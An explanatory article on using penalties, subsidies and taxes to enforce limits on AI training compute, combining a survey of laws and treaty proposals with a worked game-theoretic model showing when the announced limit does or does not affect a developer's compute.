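# Enforcing limits on AI compute with penalties and subsidies: what game-theoretic models show

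## Compute limits and the parts of the game

Compute is the arithmetic that computers perform when developers train and run AI models. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it, so governments and researchers have proposed regulating AI partly by regulating compute. A regulator could forbid developers to exceed a limit, or it could charge a penalty for each unit of compute above the limit and perhaps pay a subsidy for each unit below it. Under the second scheme, a developer weighs the penalty and any subsidy against what the compute would earn, and a sensible regulator takes this into account when designing the scheme. Economists call this a game because the best choice for one party depends on what the other does.

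In some cases the announced limit is the part that matters and the rates merely enforce it, but in others this is quite wrong. A small model is enough to tell the cases apart. A search found no single paper that treats this exact game both in one period and over time, so the results for the worked example are derived from its stated formula. Results from the literature are cited by author.

### Counting operations

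*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part, and the total is abbreviated as FLOP. The paper's example is the A100, an older NVIDIA processor for AI work. It is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of these processors a week. A real training run would take longer, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The total is easy to confuse with the speed, which engineers write as FLOP/s. Some proposals limit the total, some limit the speed, and some limit both.

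There is less agreement on which compute to include in the total. A recital in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, includes all compute used to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. That estimate is probably too low now that developers run large reinforcement-learning stages after pre-training.

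Compute appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Still, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They argue that it generally should not determine on its own which safeguards a developer must adopt. A scheme that charges per unit of compute relies on the measure much more heavily than an initial filter does.

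### Thresholds for duties and limits on compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may face fines, up to a ceiling, if it neglects these duties. But the threshold does not stop the provider from training at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, and there is no charge for the extra operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 similarly imposed reporting duties from 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

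Compute limits that developers may not exceed are still only treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which give figures for such a limit. The four, all from 2025, are a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

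| Proposal | Training compute above which a developer comes under supervision | Training compute that no developer may exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ |

The strict limits span a factor of a thousand, from roughly 5,300 A100 processor-weeks to 5.3 million. One proposal sets an outright ceiling at 10²⁵ operations, two others require a licence at that level, and European law requires notification and the duties that follow. Two of the proposals also cap speed, Miotti and colleagues at 10¹⁹ operations per second and Aguirre at 10²⁰. At Aguirre's top speed, a developer would reach his ceiling on total operations in a little under four months.

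None of these numbers can stay fixed for long, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold therefore has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. Their analysis ends at detection, and they leave open what response should follow a violation and what would make that response a deterrent.

### What laws and bills charge for in late 2026

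American legislators have mostly kept using compute thresholds to decide which developers have legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much of the debate over the bill is about how far states may add their own duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. A Utah bill with the same threshold would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

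When politicians do want to ban an AI system, they tend to define it by what it can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic uses expected harm instead. Mother Jones reported that it would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

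*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on, among other things, data-centre electricity, cloud computing, chips, AI revenue and tokens (the small pieces of text in which companies meter the use of their models). None of its 34 headings is a charge per operation. The closest proposal in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced on 6 August. It would tax the value of the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever comes out higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue and rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A few months earlier, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Casar wanted the tax to measure computing power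 as well, in both training and use, so that companies could not game the token count. His office's announcement of the bill mentions only tokens and revenue.

Other proposals would tax compute indirectly. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax that rises with a data centre's energy consumption, as Jacobs describes in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Senator Ron Wyden's discussion draft would tax the gross receipts of data-centre services, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, believe to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Electricity is a fair but imperfect proxy for compute, since a developer that buys more efficient chips can perform more operations and pay less tax. A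 tax on tokens or receipts misses compute used to train a model that the developer has not yet sold.

A search of laws and bills up to the start of December 2026 found none that charges by the unit of compute or pays for compute left unused. Faivre and Cen note that the economists Korinek and Lockwood consider a compute tax among several other taxes. Present subsidies instead make data centres cheaper to build, through the sales-tax exemptions, property-tax abatements and accelerated depreciation that Ramzanali describes. This could change, because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and Wyden is due to chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. With a Republican in the White House, though, the scope and timing of any new AI law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's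 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The regulator, the developer and their numbers

The game has two players to begin with, a regulator and a developer. The regulator announces three numbers: a limit L, a penalty rate p for each unit of compute above the limit, and a subsidy rate s for each unit below it. The developer sees them and chooses its compute for the period, x. If x is greater than L, the developer pays p(x − L). If x is smaller, it receives s(L − x). The subsidy rate may be zero, in which case the scheme has only penalties.

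The developer also gets something out of the compute itself. Call this its net benefit, and let it follow the formula

B(x) = ax − (b/2)x²

with a = 10 and b = 1. "Net" means that the formula already allows for the cost of chips, power and staff. The number a is what the very first bit of compute is worth after that cost, and b is the rate at which further compute loses value. An electricity tax, or the end of a tax break, would appear in the model as a smaller a.

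The analysis below relies mostly on the marginal value of compute, which is what one more unit is worth to the developer, net of its cost. It is the slope of B, which equals a − bx, or 10 − x in the example.

| Compute x | Net benefit B(x) | Marginal value 10 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 6 |
| 6 | 42 | 4 |
| 8 | 48 | 2 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | 48 | −2 |

With no regulation, the developer adds compute until the marginal value falls to zero, at x = a/b = 10. The developer's net benefit at that point is 50.

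Suppose the regulator announces a limit of L = 4. The choice of limit depends on the regulator's aims and is taken as given here. At 4 units, the developer's net benefit is 32 and is rising at a rate of 6 per unit. A whole extra unit would add 5.5, because the rate falls from 6 to 5 over that unit. Complying with the limit therefore reduces the developer's net benefit by 50 − 32 = 18, and the first unit above 4 is the most valuable of those it gives up.

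A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other has chosen. Suppose that the regulator doesn't charge per unit of compute, but requires any developer using more than 4 units to carry out evaluations and reporting at a fixed cost F. Since F is the same at every level above 4, a developer that exceeds the threshold goes all the way to 10 units, for a payoff of 50 − F. Staying at 4 gives it 32. Its best response is therefore to exceed the threshold if F is less than 18 and to stay at 4 if F is more. The threshold either holds the developer at exactly 4 units or doesn't reduce its compute at all. Per-unit charges work differently because the total charge grows with each unit above the threshold.

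### What these numbers leave out

The variable x is the total compute a developer uses in the period, measured in arbitrary units. Legal thresholds usually apply to one model at a time, so a developer could train ten models just under 10²⁵ operations each without triggering the European presumption. In the example, all ten runs would count towards x.

The shape of the benefit curve is also an assumption. Steadily falling marginal value is convenient, and it is reasonable for a developer that puts compute to its best uses first. It would poorly describe a developer that expects a large reward for reaching some capability before anyone else, because the last unit of compute might be worth more to that developer than all the earlier ones combined.

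A more serious problem is that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, so two developers with the same x may end up with very different models. Capability is in turn an imperfect proxy for harm, which also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on a proxy may misprice harms that vary with context or location, and they regard the expected harm of catastrophic risks as inherently speculative. The game leaves out these differences and applies the same charge to a unit of compute whether it is used for a weather forecast or for a model that finds security flaws in other people's software.

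## Why the announced limit drops out when penalty and subsidy rates are equal

The simplest case to analyse is an equal-rate scheme, in which the penalty and subsidy rates are both t. A developer that uses x units of compute under a limit of L units pays t(x − L), where a negative payment is a subsidy. As long as the developer stays in the scheme, the rate alone determines how much compute it uses, and that amount need not be close to L. Under a stricter limit, the developer uses the same amount of compute but pays a larger penalty or receives a smaller subsidy, and it may owe a penalty where it would otherwise have received a subsidy.

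### Deriving the developer's choice

The developer picks the x that makes its net benefit, after the payment, as large as possible:

B(x) − t(x − L) = ax − (b/2)x² − tx + tL

Consider what happens to this total when the developer adds a little compute. The first two terms together rise at the rate a − bx, which is the marginal value of compute. The third term falls at the rate t. The last term, tL, does not contain x, so it stays where it was. The developer should therefore keep adding compute as long as the marginal value exceeds t, and stop when the two are equal:

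a − bx = t, which gives x = (a − t)/b

Economists call the first of these equations the first-order condition. L appears in neither. (If t is larger than a, even the first bit of compute costs more than it is worth, and the developer uses none. L makes no difference then either.)

In the worked example x = 10 − t, so at a rate of 3 the developer uses 7 units. With a limit of 4, it pays a penalty of 9 for the 3 excess units and is left with 45.5 − 9 = 36.5. With a limit of 8, it still uses 7 units, collects a subsidy of 3 for being one unit below the limit, and ends up with 45.5 + 3 = 48.5. At a rate of 6, it uses 4 units under every limit in the table.

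| Rate t | Limit L | Compute x | Payment | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | pays 9 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | receives 3 | 48.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | pays 24 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | none | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | receives 18 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | receives 36 | 68 |

For example, a developer might have 7 units of compute and be considering an eighth. If the limit is 4, the extra unit adds 3 to its penalty, and if the limit is 8, the developer loses a subsidy of 3. The unit costs it 3 in both cases, so its incentive not to add the unit is the same under either limit.

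The scheme is thus equivalent to a fixed payment of tL to the developer, combined with a tax of t on every unit of compute from the first one. If the limit is zero, the fixed payment disappears and only the compute tax remains. If the limit is 10, the amount the developer would use without regulation, the scheme becomes a pure payment for restraint. At a rate of 6, the developer uses 4 units under either limit, although it keeps 8 with a limit of zero and 68 with a limit of 10.

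This result holds for any benefit curve. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 adds 4t to the developer's payoff at every amount of compute, so it doesn't change which amount the developer prefers. This is true even if the developer expects a large reward for reaching some capability. Suppose it gains an extra 30 on reaching 9 units. At a rate of 6, it uses 9 units instead of 4, because the reward is worth the additional tax. As the rate rises further, it stays at 9 until the rate is about 8.7, then drops abruptly to little more than 1 unit. That developer could badly surprise a regulator, but changing the limit would not change how much compute it uses.

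### Marginal payments and lump sums

This result depends on whether a payment varies with the decision at hand or is a lump sum that the decision cannot change. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (2026) applies the same distinction to a firm whose capacity a regulator controls. A capacity subsidy changes how much the firm wants to invest, while a common entry fee changes only whether it wants to operate.

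One of the paper's examples is a computing subsidy in the Chinese province of Hunan. Since 2025 the province has paid 10% of eligible construction spending on sufficiently large and energy-efficient computing facilities, up to 20 million yuan. For a facility that costs 100 million yuan, this is a marginal payment, since each further million of spending brings in another 100,000. But the subsidy reaches its ceiling at 200 million yuan of spending, so for a facility that costs a billion it is a lump sum. It may help the owner decide to build, but it gives no reason to build larger.

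Most subsidies in this field, including Hunan's, reward more computing, whereas the subsidy in the equal-rate scheme rewards units left unused. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses "compute subsidy" to mean that the government bears part of the cost of using compute. In the worked example, a payment of 2 for each unit used would raise the developer's compute from 10 to 12.

### What a compute tax does to safety

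If we set aside the lump sum, research on compute prices also applies to the equal-rate scheme. The usual argument for charging for compute is that developers do not bear all the harm their work may cause. Faivre and Cen observe that private companies capture the gains from frontier AI, while the unlikely but very large risks fall on society and future generations. A tax set to match the harm that falls on others is called a Pigouvian tax.

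But using less compute does not necessarily reduce danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute at a given price per unit and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a race, and better safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The model has no announced limit. An equal-rate scheme would add t to the price and give each developer's payoff a constant that would not affect its choices.

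Solving the model numerically for identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the compute spent on each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are equal, the price rise helps only when θ is above 1. Otherwise, developers respond to the higher price by cutting safety work so much that the harm outweighs the benefit of weaker systems. The model is an abstract picture of a race, and nobody knows the true value of θ. Still, a regulator that gets a developer's compute down from 10 units to 4 needs to find out how much of the reduction came from safety work.

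### The closest published model

The closest proposal in the literature to the one-period game is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), in which governments would give AI companies free annual allowances for the compute they use to run models for customers. A company that needs more could buy allowances from others, and an efficient company could sell its surplus. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that a cap on all compute would damage research. Their main concerns are energy use and the ability of small companies to compete.

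In their model, a company that uses x operations suffers a loss from imperfect performance of 1/xᵏ, which shrinks as x grows. It also pays a running cost of c per operation. (The letters c and t replace the paper's a and b, which have other meanings here.) Without regulation, the company's best choice is

x = (k/c)^(1/(k+1))

Now give it an allowance of F operations and let it trade at a price of t. If it sells whatever it does not use, its payoff is

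−1/xᵏ − cx + t(F − x)

The last term is the equal-rate scheme with F in the role of the limit. The best choice becomes

x = (k/(c + t))^(1/(k+1))

and F has vanished, just as L did. The allowance determines only how much the company buys or sells. Bornstein and Bedi emphasise a different consequence, that the company always uses fewer operations than it would without the system. This is true because the price of an allowance acts as an additional running cost. They also show that a company with a large enough allowance ends up better off than with no regulation.

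The paper's formula gives the same kind of answer as the worked example, even though the benefit curve has a different shape. With k = 1 and both the running cost and the allowance price at 0.01, the company uses 10 operations without regulation and about 7.1 with it, whether its allowance is 5 or 50.

The model holds the price fixed, whereas in a real cap-and-trade system the government fixes the total number of allowances and the price adjusts. The total then restricts compute. One company's share of the allowances still does not restrict its compute, provided the company is too small to move the price. It is doubtful that the companies are that small, since Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for leading AI models as an oligopoly.

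Other recent models deal with different problems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms choosing how fast to develop AI would slow down without government intervention. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a regulator, but it assumes that allocations are enforceable and that the AI lab has no private objective, so the lab uses whatever compute the regulator assigns. The limit drops out of the equal-rate game because the developer has its own aims and can pay to pursue them.

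### Four assumptions behind the result

The limit is certain to drop out only if the two rates are equal and constant. If the penalty rate differs from the subsidy rate, or if the rate rises with the size of the excess, the limit can affect the developer's choice. For example, if the charge for a little more compute equals the developer's current distance above the limit, it is 1 at one unit over and 2 at two units over. The developer then stops where 10 − x = x − L, which gives 7 units under a limit of 4 and 9 under a limit of 8. The limit affects the choice here because moving it changes the charge for the next unit.

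The regulator must also fix the limit in advance, without reference to what the developer does. Bornstein and Bedi's theorem treats the allowance as given, but their own allocation rule makes it proportional to the number of operations the company uses, which breaks this requirement. If the limit in the worked example is 90% of the developer's own compute, the developer pays for only a tenth of each additional unit. A nominal rate of 6 then becomes an effective rate of 0.6, and compute falls from 10 to just 9.4. If the limit is 100% of its own compute, the scheme has no effect. At 110%, which a company with unusually efficient hardware could obtain under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, every extra unit earns money and compute rises to 10.6.

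Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European Union's carbon market uses a two-year rolling average to measure output. Averaging delays the reward for using more compute but doesn't remove it. Their rule would still encourage companies to use less power per operation, which is a large part of what Bornstein and Bedi want, but it is a poor way to reduce the number of operations.

A third assumption is that having more cash does not change how much compute a developer buys. The developer in the example simply adds the cheque for 18 to its profits. A start-up that cannot borrow might instead spend it on chips it could not otherwise afford, and then a more generous limit would lead to more compute. The assumption looks safer for the largest developers, which can raise billions from investors.

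The fourth assumption is that the developer stays in the scheme.

### What the limit still decides

At a rate of 6 and a limit of 4, the developer uses exactly 4 units and no money changes hands. This apparently perfect compliance comes from the rate, which the regulator has set equal to the marginal value of compute at 4 units. At that rate, the developer would use 4 units whatever limit was announced. Its payoff is 32, compared with 50 without regulation. A developer bound by law must accept this loss, but one that can move abroad or refuse to sign a voluntary agreement will do so.

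Developers who can refuse a scheme will join only if they do at least as well inside it as outside. The lump sum is the natural way to meet this participation condition. *A Tax-Subsidy Scheme for Efficient Investment in Renewable Generation Capacity* (2024) uses one this way for electricity producers. The constant parts of its payments don't change a producer's incentives to generate and invest, but they affect whether the producer takes part and what the scheme costs. The smallest sufficient payment equals the producer's profit outside the scheme minus its profit inside before the payment.

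The same calculation works for the AI developer. At a rate of 6, it uses 4 units, earns 32 from them and pays 24 in tax, which leaves 8 before the cheque. Outside the scheme it would have 50, so the cheque must be at least 42. Since the cheque is 6L, the regulator must announce a limit of at least 7. With a limit of 7, the developer still uses 4 units and receives 6 × 3 = 18 after tax, which exactly replaces the benefit it gave up.

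It is no accident that 7 lies halfway between 10 and 4. The developer gives up six units, whose marginal value runs in a straight line from 6 down to 0, so on average they were worth 3 each. The subsidy pays 6 for each unit below the limit. Paying for half of the six units is therefore enough, and this puts the limit three units above the developer's actual compute. For any rate up to 10, the required limit in the example is 10 − t/2:

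| Rate t | Compute x | Lowest limit the developer accepts | Subsidy it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The allowance is exactly at the midpoint only if the curve is a straight line. With Bornstein and Bedi's curve and the numbers used above, the company needs an allowance of about 8.3 operations, slightly less than the midpoint of 8.5. The announced limit still has to be well above the compute that the regulator expects. Whether the reduction is worth the subsidy depends on the cost of public money, which cannot be inferred from the developer's choice.

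The limit affects compute only through the developer's decision to join the scheme, and in this example a looser limit leads to less compute. With a limit of 6.9, the developer would keep 49.4 by joining, which is less than it would keep outside, so it stays out and uses 10 units. With a limit slightly above 7, it joins and uses 4. In both cases, the announced limit is a poor forecast of how much compute the developer uses.

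The result depends heavily on what the developer can earn outside. If leaving would cost it 10, perhaps because some customers buy only from participants, staying out would be worth 40 and a limit of about 5.3 would be enough. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers enter or leave their race, so their results don't address this. Bornstein and Bedi want to give allowances away because companies that had to buy them might relocate, a problem they call "AI leakage". In the game, free allowances are a lump sum that pays companies to stay, and they work only if a company that relocates loses them.

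Access to other labs' compute and data can also induce developers to join a scheme. Because no world government can force them to join one, Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that arranges for AI labs to share these resources, charges a fee for each deal and spends the proceeds on safety research. A lab joins if it gains more from the deal than it pays in fees, and if the fee is lower than the cost of finding and arranging a partnership directly. Kapelko believes that large labs would comfortably meet both conditions, but he offers this as a working hypothesis and has not measured it.

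The second condition has a counterpart in the compute game. A developer may have better alternatives than staying out, such as joining with one subsidiary and running its largest models through another. It would then collect the subsidy and keep its compute, and the regulator would gain nothing from a limit of 7.

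## When the announced limit changes what the developer does

When the penalty and subsidy rates are equal, the limit does not affect how much compute the developer uses, because one more unit costs the developer t wherever the limit is. In most other schemes, the cost of that unit depends on which side of the limit the developer is on, or how far past it the developer has gone. The limit then affects the developer's choice, sometimes in ways a regulator would not want.

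Economists worked out most of these responses for factories that face limits on pollution. A factory's emissions correspond to compute, and its cost of cutting them corresponds to the benefit an AI developer gives up by using less compute. The discussion below assumes that the developer cannot opt out of the law and that the regulator observes its compute exactly.

### Penalties without a subsidy

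The simplest change is to drop the subsidy, so that the developer neither pays nor receives anything below the limit. With a limit of 4, the developer will use at least 4 units, because each is worth something to it and leaving them unused earns nothing. Whether it uses more depends on the marginal value of compute at the limit, which is 6.

If the penalty rate is below 6, a little excess is worth more than it costs. The developer carries on until the marginal value has fallen to p, just as it would under equal rates. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, finds the same for a polluter whose fine is proportional to its excess. If the rate is 6 or more, even the first bit of excess loses money, and the developer stops at the limit. For any limit below 10, its compute is

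x = the larger of L and (a − p)/b

| Rate | Compute, penalty only | What the developer keeps | Compute, equal rates | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 36.5 | 7 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 32.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 4 | 32 | 1 | 36.5 |

The developer uses the same amount of compute under both schemes at rates up to 6, but different amounts at higher rates. At a rate of 9, the developer under the equal-rate scheme cuts its compute to 1 unit, because the regulator pays it 9 for each of the 3 units it leaves unused below the limit of 4. Without the subsidy, it has no reason to go below the limit.

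The limit therefore affects the developer's compute use when the penalty rate is high enough to enforce it. At a penalty rate of 9, the developer uses 5 units under a limit of 5 and 3 units under a limit of 3. At a rate of 3, it uses 7 units under any limit below 7, so a regulator that lowers the limit from 6 to 4 only raises the penalty it collects from 3 to 9.

Chávez (2000), in *Notes on Enfocing Environmental Policies*, states that a polluting firm complies with a standard if and only if its marginal gain from violating, measured at the standard, is no greater than the expected marginal penalty for a slight violation. Penalties for large violations don't affect this decision, provided that the marginal penalty never falls as the violation grows.

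With penalties alone, a regulator can also set the rate higher than necessary. Raising it from 6 to 9 has no effect on the developer in the example, which pays nothing in either case, but it protects the regulator if it has underestimated the value of compute. Suppose the first bit of compute is worth 12 instead of 10, so that the marginal value at the limit is 8. A rate of 9 still holds the developer at 4 units, whereas a rate of 6 lets it go to 6. When the penalty and subsidy rates are equal, there is no such margin for error, because every change in the rate or in the value of compute changes the amount used. In practice, legal caps on fines and weak detection restrict how large the margin can be.

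The drawback of this robustness is that the scheme never gets the developer to use less than the limit. With a limit of 8 and a rate of 3, the developer uses 8 units, whereas under equal rates it would have sold the eighth unit back for 3.

### Penalties and subsidies at different rates

If the regulator keeps the subsidy but sets it lower than the penalty, at s = 3 and p = 9, a developer at the limit of 4 stays there. A unit of compute at that point is worth 6 to the developer, which is less than the 9 it would pay in penalties for using one more unit and more than the 3 it would earn in subsidies for using one fewer.

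In general, when s is no greater than p, the developer stops at the limit if its marginal value there lies between the two rates:

s ≤ a − bL ≤ p

If the marginal value of compute at the limit is above the penalty rate p, the developer exceeds the limit and uses (a − p)/b. If it is below the subsidy rate s, the developer stays under the limit and uses (a − s)/b. With a subsidy rate of 3 and a penalty rate of 9, the developer uses exactly the permitted amount for any limit from 1 to 7. Under a limit of zero, it would use 1 unit and pay the penalty, and under a limit of 9, it would use 7 and collect the subsidy.

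This formula includes the two earlier schemes. With a subsidy rate of zero, the range of limits that the developer obeys extends up to 10, the amount it would use without regulation. The range narrows as the penalty and subsidy rates get closer. When they are equal, it is a single point, so changing the announced limit doesn't change how much compute the developer uses.

Utilities and environmental agencies already use similar schemes. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) studies stepped prices, under which a firm pays one price per unit of pollution up to a certain level and a higher price beyond it. A compute scheme with rates of 3 and 9 is a stepped price plus a fixed payment of 12 to the developer (the subsidy rate times the limit). Like the lump sum in the equal-rate scheme, the fixed payment doesn't affect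 the developer's choice.

Kennedy and colleagues allow firms to differ in how much they would pollute without regulation, and their formula for a firm's response has a flat stretch at each step. In the worked example, a developer that would use anywhere from 7 to 13 units without regulation uses exactly 4, which is the limit. Developers outside that range end up above or below the limit. A regulator that saw many developers stop exactly at the limit could therefore conclude that the gap between the rates was wide enough to cover them, but it would learn little about what compute is worth to any one of them.

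Trade would remove the flat stretch. In 1976, Roberts and Spence proposed a scheme that Kennedy and colleagues describe as a stepped price in which firms may trade the unused parts of their steps. Every firm then faces the same price for its next unit of pollution, so its own limit no longer affects how much it pollutes, just as a company's allowance doesn't affect its choice under AI cap-and-trade.

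A regulator might also end up with a subsidy rate above the penalty rate, perhaps because legislators cap fines but are willing to spend generously on restraint. The developer then never stops at the limit. If it is worth using the last unit below the limit, which means giving up s, it must be worth using the next one, which costs only p. The developer has two candidates, (a − p)/b above the limit and (a − s)/b below it, and has to compare what it would keep at each. The lower one wins if

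a − bL < (s + p)/2

With a penalty rate of 3 and a limit of 4, the marginal value at the limit is 6, so the developer stays above the limit until the subsidy rate reaches 9. At that rate, it is indifferent between using 7 units and paying a penalty of 9, and using 1 unit and collecting a subsidy of 27, because it ends up with 36.5 either way. A slightly higher subsidy rate moves it from 7 units to just under 1.

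Changing the limit can have an equally abrupt effect. Suppose the penalty rate is 3 and the subsidy rate is 8, for an average of 5.5. Under a limit of 4, the developer uses 7 units, and tightening the limit would not change that. But if the regulator relaxes the limit to 5, the marginal value at the limit falls to 5, below the average, and the developer drops to 2 units because it can now collect a subsidy of 24.

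### Charges that rise with the excess

A third kind of scheme makes the charge grow faster than the excess. The usual form is quadratic:

(k/2)(x − L)²

Here k sets how steeply the charge rises. The charge for a little more compute is k(x − L), which is zero at the limit and increases with every unit beyond it. The developer stops where this equals the marginal value of compute, a − bx = k(x − L), and so uses

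x = (a + kL)/(b + k)

The case k = 1 is the rising charge from the discussion of equal rates, where the developer uses 7 units with a limit of 4 and pays 4.5. With k = 9, the steeper charge keeps the developer closer to the limit, at 4.6 units, so it pays only 1.62.

(The formula also charges a developer for using less than the limit. This never comes up as long as the limit is below 10, because the developer doesn't want to use less.)

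Both the limit and the steepness of the penalty now matter at every setting. When the regulator lowers the limit by one unit, compute falls by k/(b + k) units, which is a half if k = 1 and nine tenths if k = 9. But the developer always exceeds the limit somewhat. At a limit of 4, for example, a little more compute is worth 6 per unit and adds almost no penalty. A regulator that wants 4 units of compute must therefore announce a lower limit. With k = 9 that limit is about 3.3, but with k = 1 even a limit of zero leaves the developer using 5 units.

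Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) combines this kind of charge with an ordinary price. A regulator that does not know a firm's costs pays it a price per unit of output, minus a quadratic penalty for missing a target. The scheme is a pure price if the penalty has no weight and a strict quota if its weight is infinite. Weitzman argues that a regulator can usually do better somewhere between these extremes.

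For AI compute, the combination would be a tax of t on each unit plus the quadratic charge, and the developer would use

x = (a − t + kL)/(b + k)

With a tax of 6 and a limit of 4, this comes to 4 units whatever k is, because the tax alone brings the developer to the limit and leaves no excess to charge for. The steepness, k, matters only if the regulator has misjudged how much the developer values compute. Suppose again that the first bit of compute is worth 12 instead of 10. The developer then uses 6 units if k = 0, 5 if k = 1 and 4.2 if k = 9. The steeper the charge, the closer compute stays to the announced limit and the less it varies with its value to the developer.

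Many real penalties probably start above zero and then rise, which is the case Chávez analyses. Suppose the penalty rate starts at 3 per unit for the first bit of excess and rises by 1 with each further unit. Under a limit of 4, the developer violates the limit by using 5.5 units. Under a limit of 7, it complies by using exactly 7. Chávez shows that a regulator can turn a violator into a complier either by auditing it more often or by loosening the standard. In the example, loosening the limit improves the compliance record but increases compute by 1.5 units, so a high rate of compliance is not good evidence that a limit is reducing compute much.

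A firm that reports a price can weigh marginal gain against marginal penalty in the same way. *Price Cap vs. Per-Unit Subsidies* (Dubey, Rabbani and Pinto, 2026) examines an American programme that subsidises internet connections for rural health-care providers. Under the original rules, a clinic paid the going urban price and the government paid the rest, so the clinic gained nothing from a lower bill. In the model, only the penalty restrains what the internet company charges, so the company inflates the bill until the marginal penalty equals the marginal revenue from overcharging.

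### Fixed fines and discounts for large violations

So far, tightening the limit has either reduced compute or left it unchanged, except where the subsidy rate exceeded the penalty rate. Tightening can also increase compute in a scheme with no subsidy. *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* finds that whether a firm pollutes more or less under a tighter standard depends on whether the expected penalty rate rises or falls as the violation grows.

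For instance, suppose the marginal penalty starts at 6 per unit of excess and falls by 0.5 with each further unit. Under any limit L up to 4, the developer uses 8 − L units. It obeys a limit of 4, but uses 5 units under a limit of 3 and 6 under a limit of 2. A lower limit means a larger excess at any given amount of compute above it, so the penalty on the next unit is lower and the developer uses more.

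Lawyers can create such a discount even when legislators don't intend one. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reviews a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can spend money on contesting its fine. The nominal fine is proportional to the amount by which the firm's pollution exceeds the standard, so if legal spending were fixed, a firm already in violation would not respond to a tighter standard. But a tighter standard raises the fine at stake, so the firm spends more on lawyers. It then pays a smaller share of the fine on each unit and pollutes more.

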